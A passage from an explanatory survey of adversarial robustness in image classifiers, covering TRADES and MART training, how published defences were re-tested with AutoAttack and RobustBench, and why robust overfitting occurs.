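| 2.0 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00% |
| 3.0 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.15% |
| 5.0 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% |

Increasing the weight helps most at first. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 1.0 to 5.0 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. Between 3.0 and 5.0, the network classifies 210 fewer of the 10,000 test images correctly without an attack, and only 97 more correctly under attack. The boundary error keeps falling over this range, but mostly because the network gets more images wrong even without an attack. Increasing the weight further would therefore not bring this network close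 to solving the problem.

On MNIST, the same increase from 0.1 to 5.0 raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the digits are easier to classify. The drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was measured for these networks and this loss, so it doesn't establish whether every robust classifier must lose clean accuracy.

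### The wide network and the competition

TRADES became known for its results on a wide network with the same architecture as Mądry and colleagues' best one. Zhang and colleagues also trained this network with two older losses, each of which adds a second term to the loss on clean images. In Zheng and colleagues' 2016 stability training, the second term penalizes changes in the prediction under random noise. In Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's 2017 method, it compares the prediction on the attacked image with the true label. Zhang and colleagues strengthened the 2017 method by replacing its one-step attack with PGD. All the robust accuracies below are for 20 steps of PGD.

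| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| Clean loss, plus penalty under random noise | 94.64% | 0.15% |
| Clean loss, plus loss of attacked image against label | 85.25% | 45.89% |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

With a weight of 6, TRADES has 9.6 points more robust accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' network and 2.4 points less clean accuracy. With a weight of 1, it is slightly better on both measures. When Zhang and colleagues trained their own copy of Mądry and colleagues' network, its clean accuracy was nearly two points lower than the original's.

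Older losses help show where the gain from TRADES comes from. Training for stable predictions under random noise gives almost no robustness to attacks, so the inner attack is essential. Comparing the prediction on the attacked image with the label gives about the same robustness as ordinary adversarial training, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from comparing it with the network's own prediction on the clean image instead. This evidence is not conclusive, because each older method was tested at only one setting.

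Running the attack for 1,000 steps instead of 20 reduced the best network's accuracy only to 56.43%. Adding steps evidently makes this attack little stronger, but a different type of attack might still do better, and some TRADES runs produce networks that appear robust but are not.

TRADES was also the basis of the winning entry in the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which received about 2,000 submissions. The organizers measured how large a change, in the ℓ2 norm, the five best attacks needed to fool each defence. The winning entry required changes 11.41% larger on average than the runner-up's. The contest used images from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and attackers could see only the label a defence returned, not its gradients or probabilities. The win shows that TRADES was competitive beyond CIFAR-10, but it doesn't show how well the method withstands attackers with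 full knowledge of the network.

### MART and the misclassified images

TRADES applies the same penalty to every image, whether or not the network classifies it correctly. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, asked whether misclassified and correctly classified images should be treated the same way. They trained a small network with 10-step PGD until it classified 87% of the unaltered training images correctly. They then selected the 13% it got wrong and an equally large sample it got right, and retrained the network with changes to one group at a time.

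When Wang and colleagues left the misclassified images unattacked during training, robust accuracy on the test set fell sharply. Leaving the sample of correctly classified images unattacked made little difference. Using a weaker attack on the misclassified images barely reduced robust accuracy. Adding a KL penalty on those images improved it considerably, and by more than the same penalty on the correctly classified sample. The researchers concluded that the loss applied to the misclassified images matters more than the strength of the attack.

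Their method, MART (misclassification aware adversarial training), uses the loss

BCE(p(x′), y) + β · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) · (1 − p_y(x))

where x′ is the attacked image, β is a fixed weight and p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class on the unaltered image. The last factor concentrates the penalty on images that the network finds difficult. It is 0.1 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 90%, and 0.8 when it gives 20%. BCE, or boosted cross-entropy, replaces the clean loss in TRADES:

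BCE(p(x′), y) = −ln p_y(x′) − ln(1 − the highest probability of any wrong class)

The added logarithm increases the loss more when a single wrong class has a high probability. If the correct class has a probability of 50% on the attacked image and one wrong class has 40%, the logarithm adds 0.51 to the loss. If the remaining 50% is instead spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it adds only 0.06.

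MART uses Mądry and colleagues' attack. Wang and colleagues tried the TRADES attack in its place and saw no benefit. The gains from TRADES therefore probably come from the loss used to adjust the parameters, and the change of target inside the attack seems to matter little.

The comparison on a wide network gives the highest robust accuracy during training and the accuracy at the end. The margin attack is a form of PGD that uses the gap in score between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class instead of cross-entropy.

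| Training method | Clean | 20-step PGD, best | 20-step PGD, end | Margin attack, best | Margin attack, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.30% | 52.68% | 49.31% | 50.73% | 48.47% |
| TRADES | 84.22% | 56.40% | 53.16% | 51.98% | 51.12% |
| MART | 84.17% | 58.56% | 57.39% | 54.58% | 54.53% |

MART has 2 to 4 points higher robust accuracy than TRADES, with nearly the same clean accuracy. Part of its advantage is that it loses less robustness late in training.

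In the table, when both methods stop at their best point, TRADES leads ordinary PGD training by 3.7 points under PGD and only 1.3 under the margin attack, and its clean accuracy is about 3 points lower. Zhang and colleagues' paper reported a lead of 9.6 points, but its settings were different, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, much of that lead seems to have depended on when training stopped and which attack was used to measure robustness.

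### The decoupled KL loss

Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, left the structure of TRADES alone and examined the penalty itself. They proved that the KL divergence has the same gradients as the sum of two simpler losses:

¼ · sum over j, k of wⱼₖ · (Δⱼₖ(x) − Δⱼₖ(x′))² − sum over k of pₖ(x) · ln pₖ(x′)

Δⱼₖ is the difference between the network's raw scores for classes j and k, before it converts them to probabilities, and wⱼₖ is the product of the two classes' probabilities on the unaltered image. The squared-error part changes only the scores of the unaltered image, and the cross-entropy part changes only those of the attacked image. In each part, wⱼₖ and the other image's values are held constant. The penalty therefore pulls the clean and attacked predictions towards each other, and its pull on the clean prediction may be one way it reduces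 clean accuracy.

Cui and colleagues let the squared-error part adjust the attacked image's scores as well. They also based the weights on information about the whole class instead of a single image's prediction, because the weights would be misleading if that prediction were wrong. The second change addresses the same difficulty as MART.

They report the best robustness on RobustBench at the time, and the record they chart is on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. A later version, the *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, also smooths the weights and claims another RobustBench record. These records do not isolate the effect of the loss, because many competing entries also differ in how they alter their training images and whether they add synthetic ones.

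## How are the claimed scores checked, and do they hold?

Every robust accuracy quoted so far is an upper bound, and it can be far too high if the attack used to measure it was weak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that a single successful attack refutes a defence, whereas its designers have to show that no attack can succeed. The designers usually run the first tests themselves, and many of their scores have fallen when the defences were tested again.

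### How a gradient can mislead an attack

If the gradient is zero, random or wrong, FGSM and PGD stall even when adversarial examples lie close by. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Masking can occur without changing a network's decisions. Suppose a network gives a picture of a frog a score of 5 for frog, 3 for cat and less for everything else. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves their order the same, so the network is as easy to fool as before. But the probability of "frog" becomes so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

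Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy. An improved form of PGD that maximizes cross-entropy left its accuracy at 79.67%, while a combination of attacks reduced it to 40.22%. Ordinary PGD became much more effective when they divided the network's output scores by a large constant.

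Networks can also learn to mask their gradients. The FGSM-trained networks that scored above 90% under FGSM and zero under PGD are an example.

### The defences that broke in 2018

Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. All nine were presented as robust against attackers with full knowledge of the network, but none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The table shows the accuracy that remained under the new attacks. The datasets and budgets differ between rows, so the accuracies are not directly comparable.

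| Defence | What it does | Dataset | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Converts colour values to strings of zeros and ones | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off units at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects altered images by their distance to neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| PixelDefend | Replaces the image with a more probable one nearby | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
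| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or reassembles the image | ImageNet | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with one from a generative model | MNIST | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on images that fool an earlier network | CIFAR-10 | 15% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | Trains on PGD images | CIFAR-10 | 47% |

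Thermometer encoding shows how such a defence fails. With ten levels, colour values of 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000. A tiny change usually has no effect on the code, so the gradient carries no information. The designers reported 50% robust accuracy for the encoding alone and 80% in combination with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues left the forward pass unchanged but replaced the encoding's step function with a smooth one when calculating the gradient, a method they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but good enough over many steps. Accuracy fell to 0% for the encoding alone and to 30% with adversarial training, which is worse than adversarial training without the encoding. They attribute the worse result to the weak attack the designers used in training.

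Defences that use randomness need a different attack, because a gradient that works for one random draw may not work for the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation. Ten draws per step were enough to defeat stochastic activation pruning. The paper that proposed random resizing and padding had considered a similar attack on it and dismissed the attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried it out and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

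The accuracy reported by Mądry and colleagues held up because their method doesn't hide the gradient. Gradient-based attacks succeed against it on more than half of the images, about as often as the original paper reported. Mądry and colleagues had also run the checks that expose a hidden gradient. An attack with many steps should beat one with a single step, and an attacker who knows the network should beat one who doesn't. Random guessing shouldn't find adversarial examples that grad-based attacks miss. Allowing larger changes to the image should make attacks more successful, and allowing unlimited changes should make them succeed every time. Thermometer encoding had failed the second of these checks in its designers' own results. Images made on a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while their attack with full knowledge of the network reduced it only to 80%.

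The score claimed for cascade adversarial training also held up, but it was only 16% accuracy at about half the usual perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues' network stays over 70% accurate under attack at that budget.

### AutoAttack

Athalye and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence, which takes time and skill. Croce and Hein wanted a minimum test that anyone could run without adjusting any settings. AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if it survives all of them:

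- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and resumes from the best image so far. This catches cases where ordinary PGD stalls because its fixed steps are too large or too small.
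- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same procedure with a different loss and aims at each of the nine wrong classes in turn. It catches networks whose extreme scores make the cross-entropy gradient vanish.
- Targeted FAB searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, instead of the highest loss within the budget. It still uses gradients, but it works on some networks that mask them.
- Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. It sees only the network's scores, so masked gradients cannot mislead it. It makes up to 5,000 attempts per image.

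DLR stands for difference of logits ratio ("logits" are a network's raw scores). Its basic form is

DLR = −(score of the correct class − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For scores of 5, 3 and 1, with the correct class first, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 still gives −0.5, so rescaling them cannot make the gradient vanish. The loss is positive only when the network picks a wrong class. AutoAttack's targeted version uses a slightly different formula.

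Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. For all but one, the score was lower than the one in the original paper. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. The table shows the original adversarial training and TRADES networks beside two that did badly. One of those two uses adversarial interpolation, which trains on images altered to resemble other training images. The other uses k-winners-take-all, which replaces the network's usual units with ones that pass on only the largest signals.

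| Network | Clean | Published robust accuracy | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.43% | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

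The published figures are the ones Croce and Hein list. Mądry and colleagues report 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD in their own paper, which is closer to the AutoAttack score. The original two networks each lose about 3 points under AutoAttack. TRADES still leads Mądry and colleagues' network by 9.0 points, compared with 9.4 in the published scores, so a weak attack does not explain its advantage over this particular network.

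The individual attacks' results also differ much less on the original networks. On Mądry and colleagues' network, the three gradient-based attacks agree to within half a point. Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients, does worse, as expected given that it has less information. On the adversarial interpolation network, two gradient-based attacks disagree by 34 points. On k-winners-take-all, Square Attack beats every gradient-based attack. Either pattern is a sign of masking. A researcher who ran only APGD-CE would have ranked the adversarial interpolation network well above TRADES.

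### RobustBench's rules

AutoAttack can also fail, so RobustBench restricts the networks it accepts. According to Croce and colleagues, an entry must generally have nonzero gradients, must always give the same output for the same image, and must not run an optimization procedure while classifying. These rules exclude the main sources of masking that Athalye and colleagues identified. They may also exclude a defence that works. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias but considered reliable scores more important.

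Each entry also needs a public paper, and its developers must share the trained network so that the organizers can run AutoAttack themselves. The organizers can temporarily list a network based on the developers' own AutoAttack results, but they mark the score as unverified and may remove the entry if the developers never share the network.

The evaluation software flags an entry as potentially unreliable if Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. The k-winners-take-all network triggered this warning. Running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one reduced the network's accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

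Anyone may submit a stronger attack, so the leaderboard has a separate column for the best known robust accuracy, the lowest score from any attack. In the April 2026 copy of RobustBench, this column is within 0.13 points of the AutoAttack score for all but five of the 99 entries. The two columns also match when nobody has tried a stronger attack, so a match does not prove that the score holds. All five exceptions add something unusual to the network or combine several networks. One inserts a block based on differential equations into an existing robust network, and it scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Also testing it on images made to fool the original network reduced that to 64.20%, below the original network's 66.56%.

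### MeanSparse

The leaderboard's second entry, from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), is an example of an apparent record that disappeared. The method modifies networks that have already been through adversarial training. Each channel in a network layer responds to a pattern, and its values vary from image to image. Amini and colleagues measure each channel's mean and standard deviation over the training set, then replace every value close to the mean with the mean. If the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 1 and the threshold is a quarter of a standard deviation, every value from 1.75 to 2.25 becomes 2. They argue that small variations around the mean carry little information about the image, but that an attacker can exploit them.

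They first applied this to a network with 71.07% accuracy under AutoAttack and reported 72.08%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. A later version raised the AutoAttack accuracy of the network that led the leaderboard from 73.71% to 75.28%.

However, an operation that maps a whole range of values to one number has a gradient of zero throughout that range. Amini and colleagues discuss this as an obstacle to training, which is why they add the operation afterwards. It is also an obstacle to gradient-based attacks. RobustBench therefore lists a second result, from APGD with BPDA, the trick that defeated thermometer encoding:

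| Original network | Original's best known accuracy | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard's top entry | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Network in the first MeanSparse paper | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

In both cases, the modified network scores lower than the original. MeanSparse may do no real harm, since the difference is only 0.6 points for the top entry and the original networks may not have been attacked as strongly, but there is no longer any evidence that it helps.

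### TRADES runs that only look robust

Gradient masking can also appear by chance during training, even with TRADES, which has a good record. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks repeatedly, changing only the random seed. Some networks came out normal, and others did well under PGD but badly under AutoAttack.

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-100. Normal networks averaged 24.4% accuracy under 10-step PGD and 20.1% under AutoAttack. Unstable networks had higher accuracy under PGD, at 27.6%, but only 12.9% under AutoAttack. Choosing between the two by PGD accuracy would therefore have favored the networks that were less accurate under AutoAttack.

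The problem was more common with a low weight on the TRADES penalty, small batches and large training steps. With a weight of 3 and the largest training steps, it affected all ten runs with batches of 128 images, seven of ten with batches of 256, and none with batches of 512. With a weight of 6, the setting used for the best-known TRADES results, it affected one run in ten at the smallest batch size and none at the others. The problem was much rarer on CIFAR-10, where one run in six was unstable at a weight of 1 and none at 3 or 6.

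Li and colleagues diagnosed masking because Square Attack, which uses no gradients, fooled these networks more often than PGD did. They also used the slope of the loss at the point where PGD stopped to estimate how much further the loss could rise within the budget. This estimate, the first-order stationary condition, is close to zero when PGD has converged, and it jumped when a run became unstable. In some passes through the data, the network even classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones.

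Their explanation is that TRADES compares two of the network's own predictions, both in the attack and in the penalty. The network can therefore reduce the penalty by making it hard for that particular attack to find inputs that change its predictions, without becoming robust. The evidence is indirect. The penalty's gradient spiked when the problem began, while the gradient of the clean loss stayed steady.

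Some runs recovered without help after one unusually large update. To imitate this, Li and colleagues check the stationary condition after every pass through the training data and, if it exceeds a threshold, add random noise to the images in the next ten batches. They also don't select networks saved while its value is high. With the seeds that had failed before, these steps reduced the average gap between PGD and AutoAttack from 14.7 points to 4.5, about the same as in normal runs.

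The original TRADES network shows no sign of this fault. Its accuracy under Square Attack was 59.43%, well above its accuracy under the gradient-based attacks. AutoAttack would normally expose an unstable run, so the main risk is in studies that report only PGD.

### A claimed alternative to adversarial training

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) described a defence that appeared to match the best adversarially trained networks without any adversarial training. The network receives several noisy copies of each image at different resolutions. Classifiers attached to several of its layers each make a prediction, and a voting rule called CrossMax combines the predictions while limiting the influence of any one overconfident layer or class. The paper claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Unlimited attacks on the network also produced recognizable pictures of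 the target class, which many researchers associate with real robustness.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and measured 88.9% clean accuracy and 61.8% under AutoAttack. They then tested whether the original attack was strong enough to trust by retraining the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and running the attack on this modified network. The attack found the example only 60% of the time.

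The stronger attack used only known techniques. PGD with 500 steps reduced accuracy to 54.0%. Creating the altered images on a copy of the network that averaged its layers' votes instead of using CrossMax reduced it to 32.6%. Averaging gradients over the random noise lowered it to 27.5%, and more steps, more averaging and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. When an image counted as misclassified if either this attack or a second one succeeded, accuracy fell to 10.9%, about the same as random guessing.

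Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues used only 100 test images, so their figure is uncertain by several points, but that is too little to make the claimed 61.8% plausible. They could not test the larger networks behind the 72% claim because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them. Fort found a serious bug in the first version of their attack, which had allowed changes up to ten times the permitted size. The corrected attack saves its altered images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original defence.

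### How far to trust the scores

Apart from such bugs, a failed attack can only make a network's score too high. For ordinary networks with adversarial training or TRADES, the error is probably small. Croce and colleagues note that by 2021 the two best attacks on Mądry and colleagues' public CIFAR-10 network gave scores only 0.03 points apart, although all the attacks could be missing the same images. RobustBench also includes one small network trained so that its robustness can be proved. Its true score must lie between the proven 32.24% and the 32.64% measured with AutoAttack. No comparable proof exists for the leading networks. For defences that add random noise, flat steps or unusual voting rules, an AutoAttack score can be wrong by tens of points, and only an attack designed for that defence gives a useful estimate.

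*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) makes the opposite complaint, that AutoAttack is unrealistically strong because even simple detectors can spot its altered images. This objection concerns the choice of test and doesn't change how many images the network gets wrong. The top network's 73.71% is an upper bound on its accuracy on these test images under attacks within the ℓ∞ budget. Better attacks could only widen the 20-point gap between that score and its clean accuracy, so faulty scoring doesn't explain the gap.

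## Why is robustness on training images lost on new images?

Networks with adversarial training classify attacked versions of their training images much more accurately than attacked test images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide network against PGD until it classified almost every attacked CIFAR-10 training image correctly. Its accuracy on attacked test images was 47%, about 50 points lower. It still classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly. On MNIST, the same kind of training left only a small difference between accuracy on attacked training and test digits.

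Researchers call this difference the robust generalization gap. The network evidently has enough capacity to resist attacks on the 50,000 training images, and PGD training evidently finds suitable parameters, but the robustness does not carry over to new images. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) reports that ordinary training leaves a much smaller gap, always less than 10 points in clean accuracy. In the same paper, a smaller network, a ResNet-18, was trained against PGD for 200 passes through the data and reached 84% robust accuracy on training images but only 43% on test images.

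### Robust overfitting

A model overfits when it learns details of its training data that do not recur elsewhere. In ordinary training, large networks overfit surprisingly little. Developers usually train them for as long as they can, and accuracy on new images keeps improving even after the network has memorized the training set. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) tested whether adversarial training also causes little overfitting. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked the robust test error, the share of test images the network misclassifies under a 10-step PGD attack. As is usual, they cut the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) at fixed points, in this case after 100 and 150 passes through the data.

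Robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first learning-rate cut, then rose to 51.4% over the second half of training, even as the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting. It differs from the catastrophic overfitting of one-step training, in which the network loses its robustness to PGD even on its training images.

"Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning" reports that error on new images under attack also rises late in training on other datasets, under ℓ2 attacks, and with TRADES. On ImageNet, further training of a published robust network raised this error from 62.7% to 85.5% at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Lowering the learning rate more gradually made the error rise more smoothly but didn't prevent it, and the lowest error reached was higher than with sudden cuts. Very wide networks were more robust than narrow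 ones, but at every width the final network was clearly less robust than the best one saved during training.

### What early stopping achieves

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the copy of the network from the best point in training. This alone was enough to match TRADES. On the same architecture and under the same 20-step attack, PGD training with early stopping had a robust error of 42.3%, against the 43.4% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. The TRADES result also depended on early stopping. When Rice and colleagues ran the published TRADES code to the end, its robust error rose from 44.1% at the best point to 50.6%.

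The two methods also have similar robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Wu and colleagues list 52.60% for the best PGD-trained wide network and 53.08% for TRADES, with clean accuracies of 86.07% and 84.65%. TRADES led Mądry and colleagues' original network by 9 points, but its lead is only half a point when training is stopped at a good point for both methods.

Picking the checkpoint that scores best on the test images is mild cheating, though it makes little difference to the result. Rice and colleagues got a robust test error of 46.7% for a ResNet-18 this way, and 46.9% when they instead used 1,000 held-out training images to decide when to stop training.

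They then tried the standard remedies for overfitting on the same network, each at its best setting. The table shows robust accuracies, converted from the errors they reported.

| Remedy | Best copy | Final copy |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| ℓ1 penalty on large parameters | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty on large parameters | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout (blanking out part of each image) | 53.3% | 51.2% |
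| Mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels) | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Extra images, labelled by another network | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Early stopping keeps the copy of the network chosen with the held-out images. Only the extra images improved the best copy by much, but robust accuracy then fluctuated so strongly from one pass through the training data to the next that early stopping was still necessary. Weak penalties did not prevent the overfitting, and strong ones kept the network from learning enough.

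Early stopping has a similar drawback. When training should stop, Wu and colleagues' ResNet-18 withstands attacks on only about 60% of its training images. Its best test accuracy under attack was 52.79%, so the gap has almost closed, but mainly because the network has not yet learned to resist attacks on the other 40%. Early stopping avoids losing 8 or 9 points of that test accuracy, but it does not extend to new images the 84% robustness that the network could reach on training images.

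### How many examples does a robust classifier need?

Schmidt and colleagues propose an explanation that does not depend on neural networks at all, which is that robust classification may need more examples than ordinary classification. They proved this for an artificial problem with two classes. The centre of the positive class is a list of d numbers, θ*, and the centre of the negative class is −θ*. Each example is the centre of its class plus noise:

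x = y·θ* + σ·z

Here y is the label, +1 or −1, and z is a list of d independent Gaussian random numbers. The noise level σ can be as large as a small constant times the fourth root of d. The length of θ* is √d, so its entries are about 1 in size. The learner has to estimate θ* from the training examples.

One training example can be enough for ordinary accuracy. The classifier uses y·x from that example as its weights, multiplies each value of a new input by the matching weight, and predicts the sign of the sum. Suppose d is 3,072, as on CIFAR-10, every entry of θ* is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. The weights and the new input are then both mostly noise, but their signals agree at every position and contribute 3,072 to the sum. The noise largely cancels, typically shifting the sum by about 1,400, so the sum has the right sign about 98% of the time.

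Now suppose an attacker can move each value by up to 0.25 against the sign of its weight. The shifts all add up, including those that come from noise in the weights. The average size of the weights is about 4.1, so the attack lowers the sum by about 3,100. This cancels the signal, and the classifier gets about half of the attacked inputs wrong. If the learner averages the weights over four training examples, the noise in them halves. The attack then lowers the sum by only about 1,650, and robust accuracy rises to about 97%.

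For any dimension, and for budgets ε up to a small constant, Schmidt and colleagues show that the number of examples n needed for robust accuracy lies in the range

c / log d ≤ n / (ε²√d) ≤ c′

where c and c′ are fixed constants. At a given budget, the requirement grows roughly with the square root of the dimension, while one example remains enough for ordinary accuracy. The upper limit comes from averaging examples as above.

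The lower limit holds for every learning method, however much computing power it has. After n examples, the learner is still uncertain about θ*, so its best guess is close to zero. If every entry of the guess is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the guess from each positive input and add it to each negative one. Given what the learner knows, inputs from both classes then follow the same noise distribution centered at zero, so no classifier gets more than half of them right on average.

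### From the model to photographs

The theorem describes how the number of training examples required grows as the dimension becomes very large, and it gives no count for images of a particular size. The square root of 3,072 is about 55, but the lower limit also includes a factor of ε², so it does not imply that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier needs 55 times as many images. With ε at 0.25, that factor reduces 55 to about 3.5, before the constants and the logarithm. For the numbers in the example, the lower limit is less than one training example and therefore rules nothing out.

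Photographs also differ from the model in ways that could make robustness easier or harder. In the model, each class is a single round cloud, and the noise in each value is independent of the noise in the others. Pictures of cats do not cluster around one average cat, and neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. Schmidt and colleagues point out two reasons their result might not apply in practice. Real images may contain much less noise relative to the signal. A learning method may also start with useful knowledge about the classes, whereas the proof assumes that every direction of θ* is equally likely. Convolutional networks already build in some of this knowledge, because they detect the same patterns everywhere in an image.

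A second model in the same paper shows that the number of examples needed for robustness depends on the data. Its inputs consist only of the values +1 and −1, much like the nearly black-and-white digits of MNIST. Rounding each value to the nearer one undoes any attack that changes each value by less than 1, so a classifier that rounds needs only one training example even for robust accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues found that a thresholding layer, which does similar rounding, let MNIST networks become robust with far fewer images but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

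Training on subsets of real datasets gives more direct evidence. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, networks needed many more images to reach a given robust accuracy than to reach the same clean accuracy. SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers, is large enough that clean accuracy levelled off while robust accuracy kept improving with more images. CIFAR-10 may be too small, and later researchers raised robust accuracy on it by adding images. A shortage of data would make a network prone to overfitting, but it does not explain what the network learns late in training that makes it less robust.

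### Attacked images with the wrong labels

Adversarial training gives every attacked image the label of the original. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that this label often no longer fits. Suppose an attack makes pictures of frogs slightly ambiguous, so that the correct label for each would be 90% "frog" and 10% something else. Labelling them all as frogs has the same effect as mislabelling a tenth of them. Even a mild change matters, because the attack alters every image in the training set. Wrong labels also cause overfitting in ordinary training, where a network can fit them only by memorizing individual pictures.

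To separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the training method, Dong and colleagues attacked 5,000 training images once, then trained a new network on the altered images in the ordinary way. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, twice the usual one, the network overfitted strongly even without attacks during training. It did not overfit when trained on the original images or on images with random noise of up to 80/255. Altered images therefore cause overfitting only if the alteration pushes them towards another class.

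Further experiments support the same explanation. Robust overfitting faded with a smaller perturbation budget, and also with training only on images that a group of networks classified with high confidence. When adversarial training continued for more than 1,000 passes through the training data, the robust test error of a fairly large network eventually fell again. Researchers had seen this second fall in ordinary training, mostly on data with many wrong labels. Rice and colleagues, who trained for much less time, had concluded that robust overfitting was a separate phenomenon.

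If wrong labels are the cause, better labels should help. Dong and colleagues first trained a network adversarially, then used its predictions on attacked images to label the training data for a second network. They softened these predictions slightly and averaged them with the original labels, giving the predictions 80% of the weight. If the softened prediction for a picture of a frog is 60% frog and 40% cat, the new label is 68% frog and 32% cat. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack as the measure of robustness.

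| Labels | Robust, best copy | Robust, final copy | Clean, final copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.35% | 41.42% | 84.91% |
| Blended | 49.05% | 48.80% | 84.47% |

Correcting the labels in this way reduces the drop in robustness after the best checkpoint from 5.93 points to 0.25. The best checkpoint itself improves by only 1.7 points, so the correction doesn't produce a much more robust network.

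It is less certain that the original labels were wrong. The 8/255 budget is supposed to be too small to change what a picture shows, although people do misread some attacked images. Dong and colleagues argue that an adversarially trained network's predictions come close to the true label probabilities, but their proof works only if many training images lie close together, which is doubtful for photographs. Softer labels could also help by discouraging the network from becoming extremely confident about its training images.

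In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence that attacking some images during training adds very little robustness. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and picked out the images that it classified correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget could make it misclassify. Reducing the attack on these borderline images to a tenth of the budget, or omitting it, had almost no effect on the network's robustness. The reduced attack also improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on images farther from the decision boundary made the network much less robust.

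They think that fully attacked borderline images contain few patterns that recur in other images. Adversarial training makes the network robust in a region around each training image, and they think the decision boundary between these regions becomes so convoluted that new images easily end up on the wrong side. Their experiment does not observe this boundary directly, and they are mainly concerned with the loss of clean accuracy. But the result fits the label-noise explanation well, since an attack is most likely to make the label doubtful when the image was already borderline.

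### Sharp minima

Another explanation is that training may end in a sharp minimum, a narrow valley where small changes to the parameters raise the loss considerably, rather than in a broad valley where they barely affect it. The network then depends on precise parameter values, which may be tuned to peculiarities of the training images.

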